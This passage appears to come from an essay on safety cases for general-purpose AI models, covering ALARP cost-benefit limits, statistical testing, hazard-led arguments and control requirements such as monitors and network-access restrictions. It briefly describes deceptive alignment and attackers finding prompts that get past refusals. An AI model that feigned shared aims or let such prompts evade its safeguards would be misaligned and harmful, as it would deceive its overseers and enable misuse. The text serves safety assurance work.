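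Developers still need such estimates under ALARP. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would seem to be infinite, and they suggest using ALARP to deal with this. But ALARP requires developers to compare a measure's cost with its benefit. If society values the harm at £10 trillion, a measure that reduces its probability by one in a billion is worth £10,000. If the harm counts as infinite, so does the benefit of every such measure, and no cost is disproportionate. Developers can therefore use ALARP here only if they put a finite value on the catastrophe.

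Statistical testing is also harder to apply to misuse, because attackers choose their inputs. If one prompt in a million gets past a model's refusals, a random test with 100,000 prompts has a 90 per cent chance of finding none. Once an attacker finds and publishes such a prompt, anyone who copies it can get past the refusals. The average failure rate across ordinary users is therefore a poor measure of this risk.

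### Hazards at the top, requirements underneath

There is a good case that only an argument organised around risk can extend to general-purpose models, because people can list some of the things such a model must not help to cause, but not everything it should do. Feakins and colleagues sketch such an argument. Its top claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and its branches cover two hazardous events: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) capabilities, and deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developers' aims. For each, whoever writes the argument has to show what the developers did during development, at deployment and afterwards. Feakins and colleagues want evidence from the model's whole life because they think most existing proposals rely too much on tests just before release.

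The list of harms may be incomplete, as with any argument from sources of failure, and it depends partly on which harms people choose to include. Feakins and colleagues discuss one definition of catastrophe that requires at least billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, which excludes psychological harm from sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They ask whether a badly specified goal is a hazard only when it causes damage on that scale, and who should decide.

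The opposing view, that nobody can check a risk claim at this level without requirements, is also largely right. Feakins and colleagues give an example of reducing CBRN risk. Developers cannot remove all the dangerous information from the training data, so they train the model on human feedback. Because that method is imperfect, they add deliberative alignment. The person responsible for the risk may then accept that training on human feedback makes the model more sycophantic. Each step is reasonable, but Feakins and colleagues do not state how far any step should reduce the risk or how much CBRN risk remains. A reviewer could therefore confirm that the developers took every step and still have no basis for judging the model safe enough.

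Developers can supply some of the missing requirements by arguing from control. If a model's safety depends on it having no access to outside networks, engineers can write that as a requirement, trace it to the access-control software and test it. The classical argument works for this software much as it does for an emergency guard in a car. Other safeguards need numerical requirements. For example, a monitor might have to catch at least 99 per cent of attempts to get help with a weapon, and testers could measure this with attacks that the monitor's developers have not seen. Developers would still have to justify the 99 per cent figure in terms of harm, and the test would cover only the kinds of attack that the testers thought of.

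Requirements also become easier to write when a model has a particular job. Suppose a hospital uses a general-purpose model to summarise discharge letters. It can require each summary to keep every drug and dose unchanged, and ordinary software can compare the figures in the letter with those in the summary. The hospital can test the model on representative letters, but it has to repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model, so it needs a contract that requires notice of updates. This safety case covers patients whose letters the hospital summarises. It cannot show that the same model is safe when someone tries to use it to make a weapon, so the model's developer still needs an argument about that risk.
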